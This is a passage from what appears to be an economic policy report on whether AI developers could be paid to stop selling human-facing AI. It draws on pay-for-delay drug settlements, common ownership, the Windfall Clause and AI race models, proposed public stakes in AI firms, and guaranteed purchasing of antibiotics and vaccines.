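Uncertainty about the lawsuit changes the price of the deal, but not whether a deal is possible. If the brand has a 60 percent chance of winning in court, the generic expects to gain only 40 percent of 13.5, or 5.4, and the brand expects to lose only 40 percent of 90, or 36, so any payment between 5.4 and 36 leaves both better off. A weaker patent raises both ends of that range, which is why critics treat a large payment as a sign that the brand doubted its patent. Defenders reply that a valid patent already entitles the brand to keep copies out until it expires, so a settlement that lets a generic in a few years early may help patients. That is plausible when the settlement only sets an entry date, but it doesn't easily explain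 why a company confident of winning would also pay far more than the cost of the trial.

In the FTC study, settlements with a payment delayed generics by an average of nearly 17 months longer than settlements without one. The study estimated that these deals cost American consumers $3.5 billion a year over ten years. That estimate depends on how many deals companies would keep making, and the number fell after the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that such payments can break competition law.

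That ruling concerned AndroGel, a testosterone gel sold by Solvay. According to the FTC, Solvay expected generic competition to cut its profits by about $125 million a year. In 2006 it settled with three challengers, agreeing to pay Actavis an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years, Par $60 million in total and Paddock $12 million. Actavis would wait until August 2015 to sell its generic, more than five years before the patent expired. The companies described the money as payment for services such as promoting AndroGel to doctors, which the FTC considered worth little. If the FTC was right, Solvay was paying its challengers between $243 million and $342 million in total to protect about $125 million a year in profit.

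Solvay had to pay three companies, and each further challenger makes a deal harder to afford. Suppose a brand earns 100 without competition, and a single generic would take 60 percent of its patients at a 25 percent discount. The generic would earn 45 and leave the brand with 40. Keeping it out is worth 60 to the brand, so the brand can pay it 45 and still gain 15. But once that company has agreed to wait, a second challenger would have the generic market to itself and could also ask for 45, so the brand would have to pay 90 to protect 60.

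American law made it cheaper to pay later challengers to stay out of the market. The first company to file a challenge can earn 180 days as the only independent generic on the market, and it often makes most of its profit in that period. Later filers don't get those 180 days, so they give up less by staying out. The first filer could also block the others for a time by delaying its own launch, until Congress restricted the practice in 2003.

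Even so, companies sometimes had to pay several challengers in full. Four challenged the patent on Provigil, Cephalon's drug for sleep disorders, on the same day. Cephalon settled with all of them in 2005 and 2006, for more than $200 million according to the FTC, and they agreed not to sell generic versions until 2012. Cephalon's chief executive said publicly that the settlements had brought six more years of protection and $4 billion in unexpected sales. A fifth company, Apotex, kept challenging the patent, and in 2011 a court found it invalid.

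### A revenue pool among AI developers

An AI developer that wanted to buy out its rivals would face the same test. In the report's earlier example, three competitors earned 60 between them but a single remaining seller earned only 45, so a revenue pool failed. The last seller in that example could not serve everyone its rivals had served, because it lacked the computing power or because some customers disliked its product. A seller without those limits could copy its rivals' products and prices, earn about 60, and then raise its prices. The AI market could resemble the drug market in this respect within a few years.

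To pay OpenAI to leave the market, Anthropic would have to cover the roughly $26 billion a year that OpenAI would give up at its August 2026 pace. This assumes that OpenAI, like Anthropic, keeps 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after the costs of serving and finding customers. If half of OpenAI's business moved to Anthropic, Anthropic would keep $13 billion a year from it. To cover the other $13 billion, it would have to raise prices by about 15 percent for all its customers without losing any. The 66-cent assumption is generous because OpenAI serves so many people for free, and a lower margin would make the buyout cheaper.

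The other half of OpenAI's business would go mostly to Google and other sellers. They would profit from a departure they hadn't paid for, and Anthropic would then have to buy them out too. Each would ask for more than the last, because it would be leaving a less crowded market. A drug company usually knows about its challengers in advance because each must file for approval, but anybody with enough money can train a model or adapt a freely downloadable one. If investors heard that the leading developer was paying rivals to leave, they would probably fund new ones, if only in the hope of a buyout.

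If these payments did work, one company would keep selling human-facing AI. That might still help with safety, because the company would have nobody to race against and inspectors would have only one company to watch. But the kind of system that science-only AI was meant to replace would remain, with nearly all the users and no competitors, and those users would fund the payments through higher prices.

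If that company left too, the pool would have almost no money, because its only income would come from science. Even all the revenue from chip design and engineering simulation would not cover what Anthropic alone gave up. Sharing science revenue could still even out the losses, for example by helping a developer that was good at chatbots and poor at chemistry, but it could not make the group as a whole better off.

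The seal treaty avoided this problem because it banned a hunting method but still allowed sealskins to be sold. Furriers could keep buying them, and could eventually buy more from a healthy herd. An AI agreement could copy this if the danger came from one way of building assistants and developers had a safer way to build equally good ones. Developers who kept selling could then pay those who had relied on the dangerous method. But advocates of science-only AI object to an assistant having knowledge of people, however it is built, and an assistant without that knowledge would be a much worse product.

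The import ban is easier to copy. If the countries with most of the world's paying customers closed their markets to unlicensed human-facing AI, an outsider would earn less by entering. This might deter companies that need app stores, payment systems and business contracts. It would do less to stop free models that people can download and run on their own machines.

### Investors who own several laboratories

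A payment between companies is unnecessary if the same people own both. Suppose an investor owns a fraction s of one developer and t of another. If the first leaves the market, its profit falls by L and the second's rises by R. The investor comes out ahead when

t × R > s × L.

With equal stakes, this reduces to R > L, so the exit has to raise the two companies' combined profit, which is the same test as in the drug case. Common ownership removes the need to negotiate and transfer a payment, but it doesn't itself add to the combined profit.

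An investor with equal stakes in all three firms of the earlier example would want them to keep competing, because together they earn 60. They would earn a total of 49 if two left for science and one stayed, and 6 if all three left. If the remaining seller could earn more than 56 by itself, the investor would prefer a monopoly. The investor would not choose a complete withdrawal in either case.

OpenAI and Anthropic share investors. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI reorganized in October 2025. A month later it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, about 1.4 percent of the company at its reported valuation of $350 billion. For Microsoft to profit on its shares from OpenAI leaving the market, Anthropic would have had to gain about $19 in value for every dollar OpenAI lost. If Anthropic had left instead, Microsoft would have profited as long as OpenAI gained just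 over 5 cents for every dollar Anthropic lost. But a holder of 1.4 percent has little power to make a company abandon its main business. In general, an investor in two rivals would prefer that the one it owns less of leave, but it also has less influence over that company.

Microsoft also earns money by running both companies' models in its data centres. Nvidia sells the chips those models run on, and it bought shares in OpenAI in 2024 and agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft and Nvidia would lose sales if customers stopped using AI, even if their stakes in the developers kept their value. Large investors who are also suppliers have more reason than most investors to want both developers to grow.

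Researchers disagree about whether common ownership softens competition. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), found that American air fares were 3 to 7 percent higher because the same funds held shares in competing airlines. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reanalysed the airline data in 2022 and found no such effect. The evidence closest to the AI case comes from the drug industry. Melissa Newham, Jo Seldeslachts and Albert Banal-Estañol, in *Common Ownership and Market Entry* (2018), found that a generic maker was less likely to enter a market when it shared more of its owners with the brand. A one-standard-deviation increase in shared ownership lowered the chance of entry by 9 to 13 percent. Staying out of one drug market is a small decision for a company that sells hundreds of products, whereas leaving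 human-facing AI would cost Anthropic or OpenAI most of its revenue.

Some investors might gain even from a complete withdrawal. A pension fund that owns shares in nearly every listed company would lose its share of AI profits and of the savings at companies that buy AI to cut their costs, but it would avoid its share of any damage that AI did to the rest of the economy. If it expected the damage to exceed the lost profits and savings combined, it should vote for restraint without any payment. Its vote would count for little at Anthropic, where the trust can choose most of the board, and it has no vote at companies whose shares it can't buy.

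## The Windfall Clause and the 2026 plans for public stakes in AI companies

According to *Windfall Clause*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, Nick Bostrom first suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that AI developers could commit in advance to donating part of any extremely large profits. In 2026 OpenAI and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the public shares in AI companies. These plans are meant to spread the gains from AI, not to pay anybody for restraint. But each would create a way to move money out of the industry, and some of that money could in principle go to developers that stay out of the market.

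### A promise to share extreme profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) develops Bostrom's idea into a contract. An AI company promises to donate part of its profit in any year when that profit reaches an unprecedented level, which the paper sets at about 1 percent of world economic output. The share donated rises in bands as profit grows, as with income tax. The dollar amounts below are based on current world output of roughly $120 trillion a year.

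| Yearly profit before tax, as a share of world output | In today's dollars | Share of the profit in this band that the company donates |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2 percent of world output, or $2.4 trillion, would owe about $251 billion, roughly a tenth of its profits. O'Keefe and colleagues call these rates illustrative. They tied the bands to world output so that profits that look enormous today would not trigger large donations in a much richer world.

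The donations would help people who lose their jobs to AI, reduce inequality and reach countries that have no AI companies to tax. O'Keefe and colleagues think a company might sign to win goodwill, attract researchers and make governments less likely to tax it heavily or seize its assets. They found a precedent in the Belgian Congo, where the mining company Union Minière made embarrassingly large profits from uranium for the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because accepting would have drawn attention to the profits.

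When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, Saudi Aramco was the only company that earned enough to reach the second band. Apple, which earned about $133 billion before tax in its 2025 financial year, would now reach it too, but would owe less than $200 million. Anthropic and OpenAI would owe nothing, since even their combined revenue, about $108 billion a year at the pace of late 2026, is below the first threshold.

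These sums are far too small to pay a developer to leave the market for human-facing AI. Anthropic would give up roughly $45 billion a year by doing so. The clause would raise that much from one company only if the company earned nearly $1.4 trillion in a year, about 20 times Anthropic's present revenue. The company would presumably earn most of that by selling the products the payment was meant to keep off the market.

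### Why directors could agree to it

Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts let directors give company money to charity if the gift is reasonable and serves the company's interests. To decide what is reasonable, the courts look to the tax code, which limits a company's deduction for gifts to 10 percent of its taxable income. Payments under a triggered Windfall Clause could exceed that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that judges should consider the clause's expected cost on the day the company signs it, before anyone knows whether a windfall will come.

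"The Windfall Clause" gives the example of a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, in which case it would owe about $488 billion every year. With a discount rate of 10 percent, that promise cost about $650 million in 2019, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. The paper compares the promise to the stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually brought him more than $5 billion, which would have been absurd pay from a company worth about $100 million, but they were worth little when he received them.

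This argument is weaker when a windfall is closer. If the same company had a 10 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year starting ten years after it signed, the expected cost would be about $170 billion, and few directors could defend that as a reasonable gift. O'Keefe and colleagues expected companies to become less willing as their prospects improved, so they called the project time-sensitive. They also point out that directors who respect their duty to shareholders will sign more readily if they don't expect a windfall, which makes the clause most appealing to the companies least likely to pay.

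### A race in which everyone can lose

Giving away profits might also make developers more careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) models a race to build powerful AI, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds the clause to that model.

Each firm in the race has a capability c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is c − s. The firm with the highest score builds the AI first. That firm avoids disaster with probability s, its own level of safety, and if it does, it wins a prize worth 1. A disaster leaves every firm with nothing.

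Losing the race may still be better for a firm than a disaster. In the model, a loser gets 1 − e if the winner avoids disaster, where e is called enmity. At e = 1, a rival's victory is as bad for a firm as a disaster, and at e = 0 it is as good as winning.

Suppose the firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second firm can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat instead, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays if

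s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above Δ/e without losing the race. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

The clause adds a pledged share, τ, which is the fraction of the prize that the winner gives away, and a donation enmity, written here as w. Donation enmity measures how firms feel about the causes that receive the money. At w = 1 they consider the donation no better than a disaster, and at w = 0 they like it as much as keeping the money. The payoffs become:

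- for the winner, (1 − τw)s
- for a loser, [(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − w)]s

When there is no disaster, the gap between winning and losing is (1 − τ)e, so a larger pledge leaves firms with less to gain from overtaking each other.

### Signing before and after a leader emerges

Suppose two firms must decide whether to sign before they know how capable they will be. Each one's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and enmity is 0.5. There is a 56 percent chance that the leader will be at least 0.5 ahead, in which case it can choose full safety. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk of disaster is about 0.23. Each firm has an even chance of winning, so without a clause it expects

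0.77 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.5) ≈ 0.58.

Under a full pledge (τ = 1), a firm gets 1 − w whether it wins or loses, so it has no reason to cut corners and the risk of disaster falls to zero. Both firms gain by signing if their donation enmity, w, is below about 0.42, meaning they value the donated prize more than 58 percent as much as they would value keeping it.

Firms find the clause more attractive when the race is more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, the risk of disaster without a clause is about 0.45, and firms would sign a full pledge at any donation enmity up to 0.67. They would accept a clause even if they would rather see a rival keep the prize than give it to the chosen causes, because a race without one is so likely to end in disaster.

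Firms can also negotiate after they have learned who is ahead. For example, if the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and donation enmity is 0.4, a pledge of 71 percent is just large enough to make the leader choose full safety, and both firms do much better.

| | No clause | Pledge of 71% |
|---|---|---|
| Winner's safety | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Winner's expected payoff | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Loser's expected payoff | 0.20 | 0.57 |

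The winner gives away most of the prize, but the prize was not worth much when the winner was 60 percent likely to destroy it. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, like the cancellation clause in the earlier three-firm example.

They also conclude that firms will rarely want to abandon an early clause once they learn who is ahead. But in the two-firm example, their equations imply that the leader can often want to leave. If donation enmity is 0.4, both firms sign the full pledge and expect 0.6 each. A leader that turns out to be more than 0.3 ahead could expect more than 0.6 without the clause, so it would want to leave. A lead that large occurs 72 percent of the time. The clause is more stable when the firms' capabilities are closer together. If μ is 0.5 instead of 2, a leader would want to leave only 16 percent of the time.

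### Careful developers and absent ones

The model shows that firms might accept a large pledge to avoid a disaster that would ruin them all, but not that a pledge would persuade them to give up a market. Every firm in the model keeps racing, and the winner sells whatever it has built. Safety slows the firms down but doesn't require them to give up any customers.

The result also depends on firms caring about good causes. If a firm cares only about its own profit, its donation enmity is 1. The pledge then reduces the payoffs of winning and losing by the same proportion, so the firm takes the same risks as it would without the pledge.

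Such firms would respond better if the money went to their rivals. Suppose two firms care only about profit, so that enmity is 1, and their capabilities again range up to 2. Without an agreement, each expects a payoff of about 0.29. If the winner had to give the loser half the prize, neither would gain by overtaking the other, so both would choose full safety and expect 0.5. This revenue pool works here because cooperation preserves the prize, whereas if both firms stayed out of the market, there would be no prize to share.

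A shared danger can still reduce the payment firms need to stay out of the market. In the three-firm example, each firm earned 20 in competition and 2 from science, so it needed a payment of 18 to sign. Suppose that competition also carried a 23 percent chance of a disaster that wiped out all three businesses, and that leaving the market removed the danger. Competing would then be worth 15.4 to each firm, and a payment of 13.4 would be enough. If a lone seller ran the same risk, the payment needed to prevent cheating would fall from 43 to about 33. The firms would leave without payment only if they thought the chance of disaster was 90 percent or more.

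### Could a clause make the race worse?

Bova and colleagues assume that the winner and the losers feel the same way about the donations. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they wouldn't, because the winning company's management would probably choose where the money went. Take a chief executive who owns 10 percent of a company that must donate half its profits. The clause cuts her own share of the profits from 10 percent to 5 percent, but it gives her control over the donated 50 percent, which she can direct to political causes that a rival may detest. Larks thinks this would make executives more determined to win and more afraid of losing.

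The model gives the same result if its assumption changes. Suppose the winner gives away the whole prize and values its chosen causes as much as keeping the money, while the loser considers those causes nearly as bad as a disaster (a donation enmity of 0.9). Losing is then much worse than without the clause. A leader 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.22 instead of 0.4, which raises the chance of disaster from 60 to 78 percent.

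A commenter on the post replied that O'Keefe and colleagues had proposed paying the money to a trust outside the developer's control. Larks answered that no company was known to have set up a legally binding trust of this kind, and that management would have a lot of influence over its makeup. Larks also expected little help from boards, since many technology founders control their boards. The post proposes that all companies name the same recipients in advance, for example by paying everyone in the world the same amount of cash. This answers most of the objection, because executives would no longer compete for control of the fund.

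Investors might also prefer companies that hadn't signed the clause, which would make it harder for the more public-spirited companies to raise money. O'Keefe and colleagues take this problem seriously and suggest that companies pay the donation in shares and give new investors a stronger claim on the windfall than the charity has. That would protect the new investors but leave less for the charity each time the company raised money.

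### Whether anyone could enforce it

*Jan Leike: On the windfall clause* reproduces a critique that Leike, an AI safety researcher, wrote in 2020. He imagines a company that earns $11 trillion in a year and could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape its promise. That promise would have been drafted years earlier, on a budget perhaps a million times smaller than the sum at stake. Leike could find no court case with such unequal spending. His figures are deliberately rough. Under the illustrative schedule the company would owe about $2 trillion, which would still justify a very large legal budget. One reader replied that legal spending has diminishing returns, because after a certain point the outcome depends on the evidence and the judge.

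A law student's post, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, describes a less expensive way out under English law. Courts there usually award damages for a broken contract, but not for losses they consider remote and speculative. If a company broke its promise shortly before the windfall arrived, a sceptical judge might decide that the charity had lost very little. The court could instead order the company to keep its promise, but it generally won't if the charity gave nothing in return. A company that broke the contract would therefore have some chance of never paying. The post suggests leaving the valuation to a panel of experts chosen in advance, or promising a special class of shares, which a court is more likely to order a company to hand over.

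The company could also sell its technology to a buyer that hadn't signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would count as profit, so the charity would still get its share. But under their schedule, a company owes very little on a sale below the windfall mark. A company that sold its technology for $1 trillion would owe only about $9 billion, and the buyer would owe nothing on whatever it earned afterwards.

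OpenAI has already replaced a promise of this kind. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company in which first-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it reorganized in October 2025, and gave the nonprofit about 26 percent of the company's ordinary shares instead. OpenAI negotiated the change with its investors and with the attorneys general of Delaware and California while the company was still losing money. The change may have been good for the nonprofit, which now gets a share of even modest profits, but the nonprofit gave up its claim to nearly all the profits in the extreme case that the cap was meant for. A developer that had promised a share of its windfall to rivals could likewise try to renegotiate before the windfall came.

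### Shares for the public

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026) summarizes a more specific offer that the Financial Times reported three months later. Altman suggested that OpenAI give the government 5 percent of the company, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading developers would give up stakes of the same size, and a government vehicle would hold the shares. Unlike a windfall clause, these stakes would give the public something of value immediately.

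Sanders wants a much larger share. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would make AI companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales hand over half their stock. According to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026), he expects the fund to be worth nearly $7 trillion. It would pay out 5 percent a year, about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the fund's shares and could block decisions it thought harmful. Attack of the Fanboy's *Bernie Sanders wants every American to get a $1,000 check* reports that companies with other large businesses would have to split off their AI operations, so the public would own half of the AI business specifically.

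Neither plan was close to taking effect in the summer of 2026. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* gave the bill virtually no chance of passing Congress. Talks on OpenAI's offer were at an early stage, and Avcioglu reported that it was unclear whether the other companies would agree. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*, a less reliable source, says the deal would probably need an act of Congress and that the administration had not discussed a stake with Anthropic.

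President Trump has supported the general idea of public stakes, which he said would make Americans "partners in this revolution". His administration already owns shares in several companies. It received 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion in August 2025, and Trump later said he should have asked for more. According to TAG24, his advisers disagree about what to do with any AI shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants to put them into investment accounts for children, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick prefers a sovereign wealth fund.

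### The government as a shareholder

A government that owns part of an industry may become less willing to restrict it. *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) mentions this possible conflict. In June 2026, a government export control directive led Anthropic to temporarily disable access to its most advanced models. If the Treasury had owned 5 percent of Anthropic, the government's order would have reduced the value of the Treasury's shares.

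The government already takes 21 percent of AI companies' profits through the federal corporate tax, so a small stake would change its financial interest only slightly. OpenAI's offer of a 5 percent stake would add a claim on 5 percent of after-tax profits, raising the government's share of each dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25. Sanders's bill, which would give the government half the stock, would nearly triple its share, to about 60 cents.

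Voters may matter more than the Treasury. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor, Bill Walker, cut it by about half, to roughly $1,000 a person, because the state had a large budget deficit. Mike Dunleavy won the next election after promising to restore the full payment. If every American received $1,000 a year from AI companies, a politician who proposed closing down most of their business would face similar opposition from voters nationwide. O'Keefe and colleagues count a similar effect among the attractions of a windfall clause for companies, saying that people who hope to share the profits might press governments not to interfere.

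However, a government also has to deal with any harm that AI does, including harm the companies don't pay for. Even a government that owned half the industry would still have a reason to restrict it if it expected that harm to exceed the public's gain from AI. In Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake*, Sanders says that Americans must be able to slow AI down, and he presents the fund's votes as a way to do it. But voters would see their cheques shrink at once, and they would never see a disaster that the restriction had prevented.

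A fund can weaken this conflict by owning other investments. Norway's oil fund, which Sanders cites as a model, invests abroad in thousands of companies and, according to TAG24, holds no more than 10 percent of any one. Its income therefore depends mostly on the world economy. An AI fund could gradually sell its AI shares and buy a similar mix, so that the yearly payment no longer rose and fell with sales of AI products. Congress would have to require this from the start, because voters might object to selling the shares after a few years of rapid gains.

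### Rewriting a public fund to pay for restraint

The 5 percent stake would not raise enough money to keep OpenAI out of the market for long. A 5 percent annual yield would bring in about $2.1 billion a year, while OpenAI would give up roughly $26 billion a year by leaving. Selling all the shares at the March price would cover that loss for about 20 months. The government would probably get much less than that price, because investors who knew why it was selling would expect OpenAI to lose most of its business.

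The planned payout from Sanders's fund is $350 billion a year, several times what Anthropic and OpenAI together would give up at their late 2026 pace. The companies' current payouts wouldn't cover it. OpenAI and Anthropic don't pay dividends, and the largest profitable AI companies pay out far less than 5 percent of their value a year, so the commission would have to sell shares or press the companies for larger payouts. If the companies then stopped selling human-facing AI, the shares would fall and the fund would shrink just as it had to start paying. A revenue pool has the same weakness, but the fund would avoid it for any money already moved into other investments.

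Public ownership could also reduce the payments needed. If the fund owned half of Anthropic, it would have to compensate only the other shareholders if the company withdrew. At the price Anthropic charged for its shares in November 2026, replacing the whole business would take about $104 billion a year, so the fund would pay the other shareholders about $52 billion. The public would bear the other half as a loss on its own shares. The total cost would be the same, but shareholders would already have lost half their claim to compensation when the government took the stock. No company would volunteer for this, so the scheme would satisfy the participation constraint only in the sense that the law gave companies no choice. Shareholders would probably challenge it in court as an unconstitutional seizure of property.

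Unlike a payment, half the votes at every large American developer would let the commission try to make them all stop selling a product on the same day, so none would have to trust its rivals to keep an agreement. If it won over a few other shareholders, the commission could also replace directors who tried to evade the decision. For this to work, Congress would have to let the commission act against the fund's financial interest, which the bill's language about blocking harmful decisions may already allow. Congress would also need to make the yearly cheques independent of AI profits and set aside money for the private shareholders.

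The fund would have no votes at foreign developers, or at American ones that kept their AI sales below $200 million, so it could not prevent leakage to them. The commission might also never vote for restraint, because a president who wanted the industry to grow could nominate commissioners who agreed. The government would then own half of the companies without holding them back.

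## Guaranteed public purchasing: antibiotics and vaccines

A government can also pay a developer by becoming its customer. Britain's National Health Service pays a fixed yearly sum for certain new antibiotics, however rarely doctors prescribe them. In 2007 a group of donors promised to buy pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries before manufacturers had the factories to supply it. Both schemes made it profitable to supply something the market neglected. Science-only AI has a similar problem, because its discoveries are often worth much more to the public than to the company that makes them. But neither scheme had to keep its suppliers out of a more profitable market, as a scheme for science-only AI would.

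### Antibiotics that doctors should rarely use

Bacteria develop resistance to an antibiotic faster when doctors use it more, so hospitals save new antibiotics for infections that older drugs can't treat. This makes it hard for companies to recover their research costs. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April.

Suppose a course of treatment costs £10 to make and sells for £1,000. Each extra course earns the company £990, so it has reason to send sales representatives to hospitals. Under a delinked payment of £10 million a year, the company's income is the same whether doctors prescribe a hundred courses or ten thousand, and each extra course still costs £10 to make. The company no longer gains from overuse, but it can save money by making too little of the drug.

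Under the contract described in NHS England's official guidance, *Antimicrobial products subscription model*, companies must guarantee supply and report on their performance. They can't tie sales representatives' pay to antibiotic sales, and they must tell the NHS in advance how they plan to promote the drug.

The NHS first tried this in July 2022 with two drugs, Shionogi's cefiderocol and Pfizer's ceftazidime-avibactam. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, a trade news site, the contracts ran for three years, could be extended to ten, and paid at most £10 million a year for each drug. The Pharmacist reported that about 1,700 patients a year would be eligible for the two drugs, so the NHS was paying up to about £12,000 per eligible patient.

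In the pilot, the price depended mainly on an economic assessment of each drug's value to the NHS. In the permanent scheme, the agency that assesses medicines for the NHS convenes a panel of experts to score each drug on 17 criteria, and the total score determines what England pays. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set their own amounts.

| Share of the maximum score | Category | England's yearly payment |
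|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | Breakthrough | £20 million |
| 70–79% | Critical | £15 million |
| 60–69% | Priority | £10 million |
| 50–59% | Important | £5 million |
| Below 50% | No contract | None |

The Office of Health Economics' *Proposals for a Novel UK Antimicrobial Subscription Model* tested the draft criteria by interviewing five clinical experts and scoring five hypothetical antibiotics. These tests were a cheap precaution, since a difference of one percentage point in an antibiotic's score can move it into another band and change its payment by £5 million a year.

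A contract initially lasts three years, and the NHS can extend it to as many as 15. The NHS can also move a drug to a lower band, or end the contract if it decides the drug no longer justifies one. A company with a top-rated drug might therefore receive £300 million from England over 15 years, but can count on at most £60 million.

NHS England's tender notice, *Provision of antimicrobials to the NHS in England* (2024), estimated the total value of the contracts at £1.896 billion over up to 16 years, or about £119 million a year. The contracts were due to start in April 2026. In June 2026, a health minister told Parliament that the NHS would probably award them in November and that they would start in early 2027 (Parallel Parliament's *Antimicrobials* (2026)).

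There is still little evidence that the model works. NHS England's *NHS steps up battle against life-threatening infections following successful world-first pilot* (2023) announced plans to expand the model only about a year after the first contracts began. The pilot showed that a health service could put a price on an antibiotic and sign a delinked contract, but not that such contracts lead companies to develop new drugs, because both drugs already existed. The NHS England notice for the Pfizer contract limited eligibility to drugs with a British launch date between 2017 and 2019.

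Britain is also a small part of the world market, so few companies would develop an antibiotic for its payments alone. The PASTEUR Act, a bill in the US Congress, would provide much more money. The Office of Senator Michael Bennet (2026), who is one of the bill's sponsors, puts the programme's cost at $6 billion. Each drug would earn between $75 million and $300 million a year, according to the AMR Action Fund, which invests in antibiotic companies. If contracts lasted ten years, $6 billion would buy two drugs at the highest price or eight at the lowest. AMR.Solutions' *House PASTEUR Act of 2026 Section by Section* (2026) says that a contract would stay in force even if the government later removed the drug's target bacterium from its list of threats, which would give companies some protection against a change of priorities.

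Senators first introduced the bill in 2020 and reintroduced it in 2021, 2023 and June 2026 (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Bennet Introduce PASTEUR Act to Fight Antimicrobial Resistance*, 2026). When House members reintroduced their version in February 2026, neither chamber had voted on the bill, according to the infectious-disease news service CIDRAP's *Updated PASTEUR Act reintroduced in Congress to boost antibiotic development*. As of summer 2026, Congress had still not passed it. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

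### Promising to buy a vaccine

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that meets a set standard, at a price the buyer fixes before companies invest. It is meant to solve what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a vaccine factory costs 100 to build and almost nothing to run, and a buyer values its output at 160. The factory is worth building, but once it exists, the company can't get its 100 back by refusing to sell, so the buyer can bargain hard. If they split the 160 evenly, the company gets 80 and loses 20. A company that expects this won't build the factory. If the buyer commits beforehand to pay 110, both sides gain.

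Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, model this bargain and find that the best terms depend on how far the product has progressed. The promise has to encourage research if nobody has invented the product yet, and has to encourage companies to build enough capacity if it is nearly ready.

In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, *Advance Market Commitments*, 2020). Pneumococcus was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries, and vaccines against the strains common there were in late-stage trials. Gavi, an international organization that helps poorer countries buy vaccines, launched the scheme in 2009.

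Companies competed for ten-year supply contracts with a price ceiling of $3.50 a dose. The donors' fund added $3.50 a dose for the first doses, which brought the guaranteed price to $7. Each company's share of the fund depended on how much it promised to supply. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a company that committed to 30 million a year could collect 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. That subsidized about 64 million doses, a little over two years' supply. After that the company had to keep selling at or below the ceiling. Averaged over ten years, the subsidy added about 75 cents a dose.

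The link to capacity gave suppliers a stronger reason to build large factories. If the donors had paid $3.50 a dose until the money ran out, a single supplier could have built a small factory and eventually collected the whole fund. Doubling the factory's size would have brought the money sooner without increasing the total.

In 2010, GSK and Pfizer each committed to supply 30 million doses a year, and they promised more as Gavi requested it. By 2016, countries in the programme were receiving more than 160 million doses a year. The price later fell to $2.90 a dose. In 2019, the Serum Institute of India qualified with a third vaccine, which it reportedly planned to sell for $2.

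### Did the donors speed up supply or overpay?

Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the commitment, estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives and cost $83 per year of healthy life at the initial price. This is strong evidence that the vaccine was worth buying. It is weaker evidence for the commitment because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows when the companies would have supplied these countries without it.

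Their best evidence is a comparison with rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over much the same period without an advance commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner, and shortages were less severe. If pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as rotavirus vaccine, they calculate, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. But the comparison covers only two vaccines, which differed in other ways. It also measures coverage relative to the world average, so slow adoption in richer countries would make the programme look faster. *Unjournal Evals*, a set of outside reviews of the 2020 paper, calls for checks on how robust the paper's estimates are.

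Critics objected to the price. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières campaigned for $5 per child, less than half the $10.50 that three doses cost at the ceiling price. Critics could also reasonably ask why donors were paying extra for vaccines that GSK and Pfizer had developed with rich countries in mind.

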